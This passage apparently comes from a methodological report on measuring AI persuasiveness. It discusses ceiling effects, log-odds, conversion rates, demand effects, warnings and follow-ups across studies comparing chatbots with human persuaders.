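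## How do starting beliefs change the size of the measured effect?

A control group removes drift from an estimate, but the estimate still describes only the participants and issues studied. The same argument can shift one audience's beliefs by several times as many points as another's, because the size of the shift depends on what each audience believed beforehand.

### Ceilings and floors

Suppose one chatbot raises people's answers on a 0–100 scale by 15 points when there is room, and another raises them by 10. Among people who start at 50, the difference between the chatbots is 5 points. People who start at 92 can only move up 8 points, so both chatbots bring them to 100 and the difference disappears, which is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect happens at the bottom of the scale, where a chatbot arguing against a policy can't lower the answer of someone who already says 0. Random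 assignment doesn't help, because the ceiling is the same for every group.

Some limits on a scale reflect real limits on what is being measured. MATILDA's *Floor and ceiling effects*, a guide from Utrecht University, gives the example that nobody can sleep for less than zero hours. Similarly, nothing can be more certain than 100%. But two people can both give a policy 100 out of 100 even if one would campaign for it every weekend and the other would make no effort to support it. If an argument makes the second person as committed as the first, their rating stays at 100 and the scale records no change.

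Researchers can raise the ceiling on an attitude scale by asking harder questions, such as whether supporters would give up a weekend to campaign. Fewer people then start at the top, but the answers measure commitment as well as opinion, so they are hard to compare with those from other studies.

The ends of the scale may also affect people who haven't reached them. Epstein's master's thesis, *The Geometry of Belief Change* (2025), analysed about 70,500 pairs of answers from three surveys that asked the same people twice. Second answers tended to move away from the nearer end of the scale, and moved further when the first answer was closer to that end. Regression to the mean predicts much the same pattern, but Epstein's tests suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. The thesis proposes that people respond to how much room they have left to move on the scale. Whatever the cause, a control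 group with the same starting answers should show this movement too.

### Equal evidence, unequal points

Starting beliefs affect the measured effect even when nobody is near a limit. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 24% corresponds to odds of 0.24 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.32. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, a piece of evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor if they agree on how strongly it supports the claim. Multiplying the odds by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to their logarithm, the log-odds.

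Take an argument that raises the log-odds by 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65.

| Before | Odds before | Odds after | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.087 | 8.0% | 3.0 |
| 24% | 0.316 | 0.521 | 34.2% | 10.2 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.649 | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 90% | 9.000 | 14.838 | 93.7% | 3.7 |

All four people have received equally strong evidence. If one study recruits people who start around 5% and another recruits people who start around 24%, the second will report an effect more than three times as large. A reader who saw only the two results would probably think the second study had used a better argument.

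Correcting for starting beliefs requires knowing how people's starting answers are spread, not just their average. If everyone starts at 24%, the average rises by 10.2 points. If three quarters of people start at 5% and the rest at 81%, the average still starts at 24% but rises by only 3.9 points. Starting answers among the AI Impacts poll's audience were also widely spread.

Bayes' rule is a reasonable standard for updating probabilities, even though real people don't follow it exactly, but ratings of agreement have no such standard. An argument that persuades everyone equally might add the same amount to everyone's log-odds, or it might close the same share of the distance between each person's starting rating and 100. These two assumptions lead to quite different conclusions about how much an argument persuaded supporters and opponents.

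### Why was AI's lead larger among opponents?

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments comparing AI systems with skilled human persuaders, every persuader argued for the assigned policy. AI's lead was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of starting agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the difference, because it affects the results for AI and human persuaders alike and so cancels out when they are compared.

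The researchers suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to change. Whether this could explain the whole difference depends on how the scale works. Suppose, for illustration, that the two groups started at 25 and 68.

| | Start at 25 | Start at 68 |
|---|---|---|
| A push that closes 14% of the distance to 100 | +10.5 | +4.5 |
| A push that adds 0.5 to the log-odds | +10.5 | +9.8 |

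Under the first assumption, effects shrink by a factor of 2.3 between the two groups, almost exactly as much as AI's lead did, so the room people had left to change their beliefs could explain the result by itself. Under the second assumption, effects hardly shrink, so nearly all of the difference would have to come from the people themselves.

Starting beliefs probably do make some real difference, because someone who already supports a policy has likely heard the case for it, while an opponent may be hearing the best arguments for the first time. AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). Knowing less doesn't by itself leave people more room to move on the scale, so this gap fits the idea that new information matters. But Coppock (2016) found in 20 experiments that people moved in the direction of the information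 whatever their starting beliefs. This is evidence that both sides respond to information, though one side could still move further than the other.

A smaller lead in points also doesn't necessarily mean that AI has a smaller relative advantage. If AI moved opponents by 17.4 points and humans moved them by 8.7, while AI moved supporters by 7.4 points and humans moved them by 3.7, AI would be twice as persuasive in both groups.

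Researchers could separate these explanations by having half the persuaders, chosen at random, argue against the policy. Supporters would then have the most room to move. If AI's lead were still larger among opponents, room could not be the reason, and opponents of these policies would seem to be easier to persuade in general. If the lead were instead larger among supporters, the result would be harder to interpret, because supporters would have more room and would also be hearing less familiar arguments. Researchers could then ask people which arguments they had heard before. If novelty matters, then among people with the same starting answer, and therefore the same room, those who had heard fewer of the arguments should move further.

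### Counting converts

Researchers sometimes report a conversion rate, the share of people who cross the midpoint of the scale, because averages in points are hard to picture. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of initial opponents supported the policy after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The comparison is fair because the persuaders all argued for the same policies and the researchers assigned participants at random. But the 48% itself depends heavily on how close to the midpoint the opponents started.

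In an invented example, a leaflet raises everyone's answer by 10 points and a chatbot raises it by 25. Each audience contains 100 opponents.

| | Start at 20 | Start at 30 | Start at 45 | Leaflet converts | Chatbot converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild opponents | 10 | 20 | 70 | 70 | 90 |
| Firm opponents | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The leaflet converts 70 of the mild opponents, while the much stronger chatbot converts only 20 of the firm ones. The chatbot's advantage over the leaflet also depends on the audience. It converts 1.3 times as many mild opponents as the leaflet does, and twice as many firm ones. But if we compare the odds of conversion, the chatbot's advantage is larger among the mild opponents, with an odds ratio of 3.9, compared with 2.25 among the firm ones.

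Random error alone will cause some people to be counted as converts. If someone's stable view is 47 and random errors have a standard deviation of 11 points, there is a 39% chance that their next answer will be above 50. Measuring a conversion rate therefore requires a control group as much as measuring an average does, especially when many people start near the middle.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants who started on the opposite side from the AI's goal counted as a "flip" if they crossed 50. Those who started at 50 or on the AI's side counted as "strengthened" if they moved further in its direction. A move from 60 to 61 therefore counts as much as a move from 60 to 90, and someone who starts at 100 can never count as strengthened. The paper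 gives both outcomes as odds ratios relative to a group that read one-sided arguments on cards.

Compared with the cards, AI did best on financial choices and worst on health. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the health cards were unusually effective, which could explain part of the gap. Differences in how many people had starting beliefs near 50 on each topic could also explain part of it.

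Such ratios already inform safety decisions. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google used a smaller study of this type, with 610 participants, when it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. The report also compares the model with its predecessor, which is fairly reliable if both were tested with similar participants and topics. Comparing scores with a fixed threshold is less reliable, because a later model could score higher just because more of its participants were nearly undecided.

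On scales with few steps, researchers often sort answers into support and everything else. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) did this with a five-point scale in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In their first study, Grok 4 was the least persuasive of four models at arguing against a higher minimum wage, as measured on the full scale. When answers were sorted into two groups, its effect was 12.7 points, compared with 11.7 for GPT-4.1. That difference is well within random error, so it shows only that a close ranking can depend on the measure.

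The results of their second study, where each chatbot argued against the participant's starting view, were even more puzzling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share taking its side by 26 percentage points among people who had opposed a policy, but by only 12 among people who had supported it. The other three models showed a similar imbalance. A ceiling effect is unlikely to explain this, because everyone had room to move towards the chatbot's side. Chen and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including that the two groups differed in how easily they could be persuaded and that the study covered only two issues. More of the opponents may also have held their view mildly, and so had less far to move before changing sides. Separate results for people who started with mild and strong views would help to settle this.

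Economists often use a measure that Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan proposed in 2007. It divides the rise in support by the share of people who would not have supported the policy without the message. If a message raises support from 30% to 44%, the rate is 14 ÷ 70, or 20%. A rise from 80% to 84% also gives 20%, because only 20 people in a hundred were left to convince. The measure corrects for people who already agree, but not for how close the others are to changing sides, so in the leaflet example it would still give 70% for one audience and 10% for the other. It is also simple to interpret only if the message drives nobody away. *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) notes that many researchers have used the measure although it was unclear exactly how to interpret it.

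### Obscure issues and polarised ones

Researchers largely determine the starting beliefs when they choose the issues. Few people have thought about whether their country should change its rules on satellite licences, so many will answer near 50. On abortion, many will answer near 0 or 100. In the log-odds example, the same push raises belief by about 12 points from 50% but only about 3 points from 5%. The real difference is probably larger, because people with weak opinions also have less reason to resist the push.

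Weak opinions also vary more when people are asked again, as they did among the Americans who rated claims about Marmite. This variation doesn't necessarily bias a comparison with a control group, but it makes the estimate less precise and moves more people across the midpoint by chance. A large effect on such an issue is also harder to interpret. Someone who had no view on satellite licences and now rates the new rules at 65 may have formed an opinion for the first time, which is easier than giving one up.

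Meta-analyses often divide the shift in opinion by the standard deviation of the answers, which can widen the gap between issues. An 8-point shift is 0.4 standard deviations on an obscure issue where answers have a standard deviation of 20, but only 0.2 on a polarised issue where the standard deviation is 40.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers started with 60 debate topics, then dropped the 10 on which people agreed most and the 20 that were hardest to debate. They sorted the remaining 30 into three groups by how strongly people felt about them. The weakest group included whether the penny should stay in circulation, and the strongest included whether colleges should consider race in admissions. Dropping the topics with broad agreement avoids ceiling and floor effects, but it means the average effect applies to debatable questions and would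 probably be smaller for a random sample of people's beliefs. Grouping topics by strength of feeling helps prevent results for weakly held opinions from being generalized to strongly held ones.

The elite debaters chose the ten policies in the contest with human persuaders by voting for the ones they expected to argue most persuasively. This presumably favoured the debaters, if anyone. AI's lead over humans still ranged from 3.0 points on one policy to 9.6 on another. Some of that spread is random error, but with the same AI and the same opponents, a study that tested only one policy could have reported a lead three times as large as a study that tested only another.

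### What the remedies cost

The most informative remedy is to report the effect at every level of starting belief, for example in five bands from 0 to 100. Readers can then see whether an effect comes mainly from people in the middle, and can estimate the effect in a different audience by reweighting the bands. That estimate assumes that people who start at 30 in one audience respond like people who start at 30 in another. With five equal bands, measuring the difference between two of them as precisely as the overall effect takes ten times as many participants. A smooth curve needs fewer, but the researcher has to assume its shape. Hackenburg and colleagues' main model adjusts for starting agreement but estimates one average effect for everybody, so the separate results by starting agreement are very useful.

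Statistical models for bounded scales can account for the ends of the scale. For probabilities, a researcher can convert answers to log-odds and measure the change there, so that all four people in the earlier table show the same effect of 0.5. But 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds, so the researcher has to replace them with nearby values. A move from 90% to 100% becomes a change of 3.1 if 100% is replaced with 99.5%, and 4.7 if it is replaced with 99.9%. A few people who round up to certainty could therefore dominate the average. It is wise to try several replacements and also report the results in percentage points.

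A Tobit model handles ceilings by treating an answer of 100 as "100 or more" and estimating how far people would have gone on a longer scale. That makes sense for commitment to a cause, but not for a probability, which can't exceed 100%. The estimate also relies on an assumption about how views are distributed beyond the end of the scale, usually that underlying views follow a normal distribution.

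Another option is to divide the average change by the average room, meaning the distance between the starting belief and the end of the scale that the argument favors. (Epstein's index divides by the distance to the farther end, which suits a study of drift better than one of persuasion.) Dividing the averages is safer than calculating a share for each person. If an argument favors 100, the top of the scale, someone who moves from 98 to 94 has moved by minus 200% of the available room, and a few such changes would dominate the result. Dividing by room also assumes that equally strong arguments move people by equal shares of the available room, so it can't test that assumption.

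Researchers can also choose the mix of issues and audiences before they see any results, ideally by drawing issues at random from a long list. The large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used a large, politically balanced set of issues, so no single topic could determine the result. But spreading participants across many issues leaves few for each one. With 10,000 people and 500 issues, each issue gets only 20 people, which is too few to measure the effect for a particular issue such as satellite licences. The list also depends on the choices of whoever writes it, and one that is balanced between left and right may still have too many obscure issues or too many familiar ones.

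Comparisons between persuaders should use the same issues and randomly assigned participants from the same pool. Chen and colleagues couldn't do this for their campaign advertisement on the minimum wage because a technical fault replaced it with a blank page. They instead used an estimate from an earlier experiment, in which such an advertisement had shifted opinion by 9.7 points. After they reweighted the earlier participants to resemble the new ones on ten characteristics, the estimate fell to 5.9. The chatbots averaged 13.6 points, so reweighting increased their lead over the advertisement from about 4 points to nearly 8. Reweighting can't correct for differences in characteristics that nobody recorded.

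## Did people change their minds, or only their answers?

Even when participants answer carefully and the scale is adequate, they may have reasons to report something other than what they believe. Someone who has spent nine minutes with a chatbot that argued for one side can guess what the researchers hope to see, and may answer accordingly. This demand effect enlarges the measured change. The same person may also remember their first answer and stay close to it to avoid looking fickle. Researchers call this consistency pressure, and it shrinks the measured change.

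Suppose Ines's support for closing the city centre to cars really rises from 60 to 70, and this time she answers without slips or odd habits.

| What Ines does | First answer | Second answer | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what she believes | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Also tries to help the researchers | 60 | 76 | 16 |
| Also tries to stay consistent | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Both | 60 | 71 | 11 |

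The result in the last row is almost right only because two errors happen to cancel. A control group doesn't remove either error, because people who chatted about dogs have no case to endorse and no new opinion to hold back, so the two pressures have little effect on their answers. Researchers have to vary the pressures deliberately to find out how strong they are.

### Giving away the hypothesis

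If people want to confirm a hypothesis, telling them what it is should make the effect bigger. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this with five well-known designs from political science. In one of them, participants read a news article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, then said how willing they were to allow it. Some read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. Before the experiment, Mummolo and Peterson told randomly chosen participants something about its purpose, from a hint about the topic to a plain statement of the hypothesis. In one variant, they gave different sets of participants opposite predictions.

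The five surveys had more than 12,000 respondents. Three ran on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market where workers need a good approval record to get more jobs, so they have a reason to please the researchers. On average, knowing the hypothesis made no detectable difference to the effects. Mummolo and Peterson also offered some people money to answer as the researchers expected. This sometimes produced a demand effect, but they still detected no difference when they pooled all the experiments.

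Participants in a survey experiment might not adjust their answers to please the researchers, for several reasons. Each participant sees only one version of the text and would have to work out what the others say. No researcher is in the room to reveal the hoped-for answer with a nod. And some participants don't care what the researchers want, or do the opposite.

I would not carry all of this over to chatbots.

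When a chatbot has argued one side of an issue for nine minutes, participants can easily guess the study's hypothesis. A chatbot is also more like a person in the room than a news article is. The results with payments are more reassuring, because they suggest that many people can't or won't change their answers to fit a hypothesis even when they would be paid for it.

Another explanation is that participants weren't paying attention. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a blog post, relays this objection from a researcher named Sood, who thinks online surveys contain far more noise than most people realise. Participants who skim past the hypothesis can't act on it. The objection is weaker for experiments with chatbots, since people have to read the messages to reply to them. But people who pay attention can also more easily notice what the researchers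 are looking for.

*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by economists, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects, and that researchers who still have doubts can bound their size. For example, they might tell one group that they expect answers to rise and another that they expect answers to fall. If the effect is 12 points in the first group and 9 in the second, the effect without any demand probably lies in between. This assumes that the explicit hints are at least as strong as participants' own guesses about what the researchers expect.

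### The pull of the first answer

Clifford and colleagues found that asking people twice gives much the same results as asking once, in six studies that used students and volunteers from online panels. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports a larger test with 13,163 American adults from three survey providers, one of which recruits its members at random. Everyone took part in six short experiments, each randomly assigned to ask that person either once or twice.

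The table gives simple averages over the three samples, in points on a 0–100 scale. In the first three experiments, people who answered twice answered before and after reading something, as in most studies of AI persuasion. In the other three, they answered two versions of the same question.

| Experiment | Effect when asked once | Effect when asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| Information about foreign aid | 8.8 | 6.3 |
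| Party positions on drug imports | 11.0 | 6.8 |
| Arguments about genetically modified organisms | 16.2 | 13.8 |
| "Assistance to the poor" or "welfare" | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Affirmative action for women or for racial minorities | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| A drug treatment clinic far away or nearby | 7.7 | 9.2 |

Asking twice gave a smaller effect in 16 of the 18 comparisons. If each comparison were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more would show a smaller effect about once in 1,500 tries. Across the three before-and-after experiments, the average effect fell from 12 points to 9. The drug import experiment measured something slightly different, how far the parties moved apart, and without it the drop is about a fifth instead of a quarter.

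Clifford and colleagues could easily have missed a loss of this size. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) used data from one of Clifford and colleagues' studies, in which 453 people answered both the "welfare" and the "assistance to the poor" question on a three-point scale. The estimated effect was 0.28 scale points. Liu and Zhang then simulated a distortion by lowering one group's second answers by 0.20 points. This reduced the estimate by 0.10, to about 0.18, a loss of more than a third, but the standard test for such a distortion didn't detect it.

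It isn't clear that consistency pressure is the cause. The first question may get people thinking about foreign aid before they read the text, so that the text then has less effect. In one of the student studies by Clifford and colleagues, many people whose answer had changed said that their opinion had not, which doesn't sound like they were trying hard to repeat their first answer. Jordan and colleagues also conclude that asking twice is suitable for very short surveys, where participants should find it easiest to remember and repeat their first answer.

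If asking a question first also reduces a chatbot's effect by a fifth, then the 11.76 points measured for GPT-4o in the large British experiments would correspond to 14.7 points without that question. This is only an illustration, because texts that take seconds to read are a poor guide to a long conversation, which might make people less attached to their first answer or give them more reason to defend it.

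Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most cases, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. Whether it does depends on the size of the effect and of the study. For example, if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, first and last answers correlate at 0.8, and asking first removes a fifth of the effect, then asking twice gives the more accurate estimate of a 4-point effect in groups of up to about 1,250 people. For a 12-point effect, the limit is about 140 people per group. Large experiments on highly persuasive chatbots may therefore lose some accuracy by asking first, but the ranking of chatbots should stay the same if all their effects shrink by the same proportion.

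### Changing the set-up of one AI experiment

Costello and colleagues tested several of these worries in their first experiment on conspiracy beliefs. Participants in the standard version expected to talk to a neutral AI. Other groups had the same conversation with one feature changed.

| What was different | People | Fall in belief | Difference from the standard version (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
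| Nothing (standard version) | 333 | 10.9 | |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| The instructions called the conversation a debate | 131 | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Participants rated the theory before describing their evidence | 137 | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| The statement they rated left out their evidence | 164 | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |

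The differences allow for first answers, so they don't exactly match a subtraction of one fall from another.

Telling participants the aim provides the most direct evidence about demand effects. Those who wanted to please the researchers now knew which answers would do so, yet belief fell, if anything, slightly less. But knowing the aim may also have made other participants wary, and the two reactions could have cancelled out.

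The last row addresses a wording problem in the AI-written summaries that people rated, which often included their evidence. Someone might have rated the statement "The water company puts a sedative in the supply, as the leaked memo proves". If the chatbot showed that the memo was forged, that person could reasonably lower their rating and still believe in the sedative. When statements left out such evidence, belief fell at least as much, so people had apparently changed their minds about more than one piece of evidence.

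These comparisons are imprecise. Each had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 to 7 points, which is 53% to 63% of the standard effect. They would probably have missed a demand effect of 3 points, which would be more than a quarter of the fall. Costello and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 97% that each of these versions kept at least half of the standard effect. That is good evidence that the result doesn't depend entirely on how they asked, but weak evidence about smaller distortions.

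### What does a warning take away?

Two other studies from 2026 found that what people know about a chatbot's purpose matters a great deal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, a second saw a label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw that label along with the chatbot's instructions. The instructions included the position it would argue for and directions to rely on facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade.

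Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label, by 13.1 with the AI label, and by only 6.3 with the instructions on display. At least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI, which is probably why the plain label had no effect.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a more general warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They told participants that developers and users can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%). The true reduction in persuasion may be larger, because the chatbot argued against most people's starting position, so some of the change was regression to the mean. For example, if answers move by 8 points without a warning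 and 4 with one, and 2 points are regression in both cases, the warning has reduced persuasion from 6 points to 2, which is a reduction of two-thirds rather than half.

These results don't contradict the experiment on conspiracy beliefs. Halving the effect there would have meant a difference of about 5.5 points, just inside the interval for participants who knew the AI's aim. The announcements also differed. Participants in one experiment heard that an AI would try to change their minds, while those in the other read that it had orders to hide this from them. Orchinik and Rand add that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes.

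If unwarned participants had been trying to give the answer the chatbot was arguing for, a warning that spelled out its goal should have helped them do it. The half of the effect that disappeared with the warning may therefore have been real persuasion, and the drop is easier to explain as demand in the other direction. Researchers who show people a chatbot's secret instructions more or less invite them to be unimpressed, and some people may have played along. However, the warned participants in Orchinik and Rand's experiments reported about as much trust in AI generally as the others did. This counts mildly against the explanation, because people feigning scepticism would probably have reported less trust too.

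Resistance fits the British results well. People who had seen the instructions said they argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. They weren't noticeably angrier. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured all this after the final attitude question, so participants may partly have been explaining an answer they had already given.

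Some of the drop could also reflect good judgment. Suppose an adviser gives you seven reasons for a policy and one against. If you think the adviser is neutral, you can reasonably conclude that the case for the policy is strong. If you then discover that the adviser's job was to find reasons in favour, the seven reasons still count, but the shortage of reasons against is no longer evidence for the policy. It would be reasonable to reverse part of your change of mind, even if you found no mistakes in what the adviser said.

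Warned people would show better judgment in a stronger sense if they discounted bad arguments more than good ones. Researchers could test this by randomly varying both the warning and the accuracy of the chatbot's claims, but neither study did. People may struggle to make this distinction. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A warning that makes people equally wary of everything a chatbot tells them would protect them from false claims but also lead them to reject some true ones.

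People who had read the chatbot's instructions still shifted by 6.3 points, however much the warning reduced the effect. Without a placebo conversation, we can't tell how much of that shift came from people simply reconsidering the issue. But they also rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable than people who had seen only the AI label did, which would be odd if they were feigning agreement with the campaign.

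### Asking again months later

A wish to please the researchers should fade once the study is over. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had talked with an AI or a human persuader about British policies, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again, most after about ten months and some after only five.

| | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) |
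|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

Both columns compare the same returning participants with a control group that had chatted about something neutral. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or by people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That seems right for the 1.9 points, since few people will remember a slider position for ten months and still feel obliged to stand by it. AI also remained 1.5 points ahead of the human persuaders. Participants hadn't been told which of the two they were talking to, so they had no obvious reason to try harder to please the researchers after talking to the AI.

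The follow-up doesn't show why the other 11 points disappeared. Some of them may have come from politeness or a changed reading of the scale, and both effects would fade. But real changes of mind also fade, as people forget the arguments and hear others. If a real change typically keeps half its size over this period, the 1.9 points that remained were 3.8 at the start, and the other 9 or so were not real changes. If it keeps only 15%, nearly all of the original 12.9 points were real. To distinguish these cases, we would need to know how fast people lose opinions they sincerely hold, which a single later survey can't show. Several surveys over the first few weeks would help, because politeness should disappear within days and forgetting should take longer.

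The lower end of the interval is also close to zero. Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered a plan for the follow-up, though they used the same statistical models as before. Participants were answering the same questions for the same researchers, so a few may have remembered what the study was about. In the related experiment on charitable giving, the AI's effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

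### Does signing a petition settle it?

An action should be harder to fake than a rating on a slider. In the petition experiments, people who signed had to give their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation. The AI still raised the share of people who signed by as much as 19.7 percentage points, so it did more than change survey answers.

The rise in signing doesn't confirm that the attitude answers were sincere, because the AI seems to have changed some people's attitudes and led different people to sign. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. A check suggested that ceiling effects didn't explain this pattern. Someone who already wanted fewer mother pigs in cages could sign because a chatbot asked,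 without changing their mind.

The versions of the AI that worked best also differed. Across versions, effects on attitudes correlated strongly with how much participants felt they had learned (0.87 in the first study and 0.85 in the second), while effects on signing did not (−0.15 and −0.16). The near-zero correlations between effects on attitudes and effects on signing are less informative, since each version of the AI counts only once. The usual approximation gives these ranges:

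| | Versions of the AI | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| Second study | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Both combined | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 |

If the relationship is the same in both studies, the data rule out a close match between the two kinds of effect, such as a correlation of 0.8. They don't rule out a correlation of 0.5, which would make attitudes a rough but useful guide to action. Random error in the estimates for each version will also have pulled the correlations towards zero. In the second study this was probably a minor problem for signing, as the reported test implies that about two thirds of the variation between strategies was real. But the strategies' effects on signing were all fairly similar, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which makes it hard to find out what predicts the differences.

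We also can't infer much about individuals from a correlation across versions. If every version of the chatbot persuaded the same share of people, and everyone it persuaded signed, attitudes and signing would go together perfectly within each person, but the small differences between versions could be pure chance.

Demand effects can influence actions too. Participants were offered the chance to sign a petition during a paid study, minutes after an AI had urged them to sign. The control group could sign the same petitions, so comparing the groups cancels out any general willingness to do what a survey suggests. But people in the control group hadn't just spent seven minutes on the subject, and would have had less reason to think the researchers wanted them to sign. Participants could also sign with a spare email address and ignore any emails that followed.

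If people signed out of politeness, we might expect the AI to have less effect on requests that took more money or effort. The first study allows a rough comparison. Signing rose by 12.8 points, while donations to the organisation rose by 4.9% of participants' bonus, or about 8 pence. Participants could also raise money by clicking up to 100 times, and the AI added 2.3 clicks, an effect that was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. Politeness would produce this pattern, but people who sincerely support a cause are also more willing to sign a petition than to give money or time.

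## How do these artifacts affect claims about AI capability?

People usually cite these experiments to claim that AI persuades people at all, that one AI model persuades more than another, or that AI persuades more than people do. Each claim rests on a different comparison, so an artifact can invalidate one without affecting the others. For example, if participants change their answers just because they reconsidered the question, a chatbot that persuades no one can look persuasive, but it won't look more persuasive than another chatbot.

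The table assumes that researchers assigned participants at random and used the same issues for all the persuaders they compared.

| Artifact | AI persuades at all | One model beats another | AI beats people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric anchor | Inflates or hides the effect, depending on the number | Misleads if the models quote different numbers | Misleads if AI quotes more numbers than people |
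| Scale distortion | Inflates or hides the effect | Cancels if both models cause it equally | Cancels if AI and people cause it equally |
| Ratings in place of attitudes | Give little evidence | Can reverse the order | Can favour the smoother writer |
| Drift | Inflates or hides the effect if there is no control group | Leaves the gap alone | Leaves the gap alone |
| Ceilings and floors | Hide part of the effect | Make unequal models look alike | Hide part of the lead |
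| Demand effect | Usually inflates the effect | Cancels if both models' aims are equally obvious | Misleads if people treat a partner they take for an AI differently |
| Consistency pressure | Hides part of the effect | Shrinks the gap but probably keeps the order | Shrinks the gap but probably keeps the order |
| Few messages or issues | Adds error in either direction | Can swap models that are close | Can create or hide a small lead |
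| Reporting only the top scorer | Inflates the effect | Inflates the winner's lead | Favours the side whose best performer is reported |

### What cancels and what doesn't

When two persuaders talk to similar audiences about the same issues, as in Anthropic's comparison of its models, drift adds the same amount to both scores. The difference between the scores is therefore right even without a control group, but their ratio is wrong.

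If the chatbot and the human argue about different issues, the measured gap between them can be wrong too. Suppose a chatbot really moves people by 9 points and a canvasser by 6, but the canvasser argues about more obscure issues, on which answers drift by 5 points instead of 3. Without a control group, the researcher would record 12 and 11, and the chatbot's lead would shrink from 3 points to 1.

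Anchoring comes from the message, so its effect can differ between persuaders. Suppose a chatbot and a human canvasser both argue that a recession is likely, to people who put the chance at 30% on average. The chatbot cites a forecast of 60%, while the canvasser gives reasons without figures. If the forecast pulls answers a tenth of the way towards it, the chatbot gains 3 percentage points that the canvasser doesn't, and those points remain in the difference between their measured effects. If the chatbot had cited 20%, anchoring would have reduced its measured effect by 1 point.

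Ceiling effects shrink the measured advantage of the more persuasive chatbot. If one chatbot raises answers by 15 points and another by 10, but half the participants start too near the top of the scale to show any difference, the average gap is 2.5 points instead of 5. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many participants, so researchers running a study of ordinary size could easily conclude that the two chatbots are equally persuasive.

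### AI against people who are good at persuading

The strongest evidence that AI is more persuasive than people comes from a contest that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. It included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Three of its four experiments measured attitudes to British policies. Participants rated a policy, were paired live with an AI or a human, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated the policy again. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic.

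The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to world champions in debating.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Survey workers who did well in a tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

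The debaters had good reasons to try. They earned £30 an hour, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus that depended on how they did relative to the AI. For the coaching, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made about 54% more checkable claims afterwards, but their 1-point improvement in persuasion could be due to chance.

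AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters holds up well against most of the artifacts. Everyone argued for the same policies, so drift should cancel out. Ceiling effects would make the lead look smaller. More people dropped out when their partner was human, but AI still led under pessimistic assumptions about those who left. The exact size of the lead is less certain, because it is 6.0 points under another statistical model, which the researchers used to judge the coaching.

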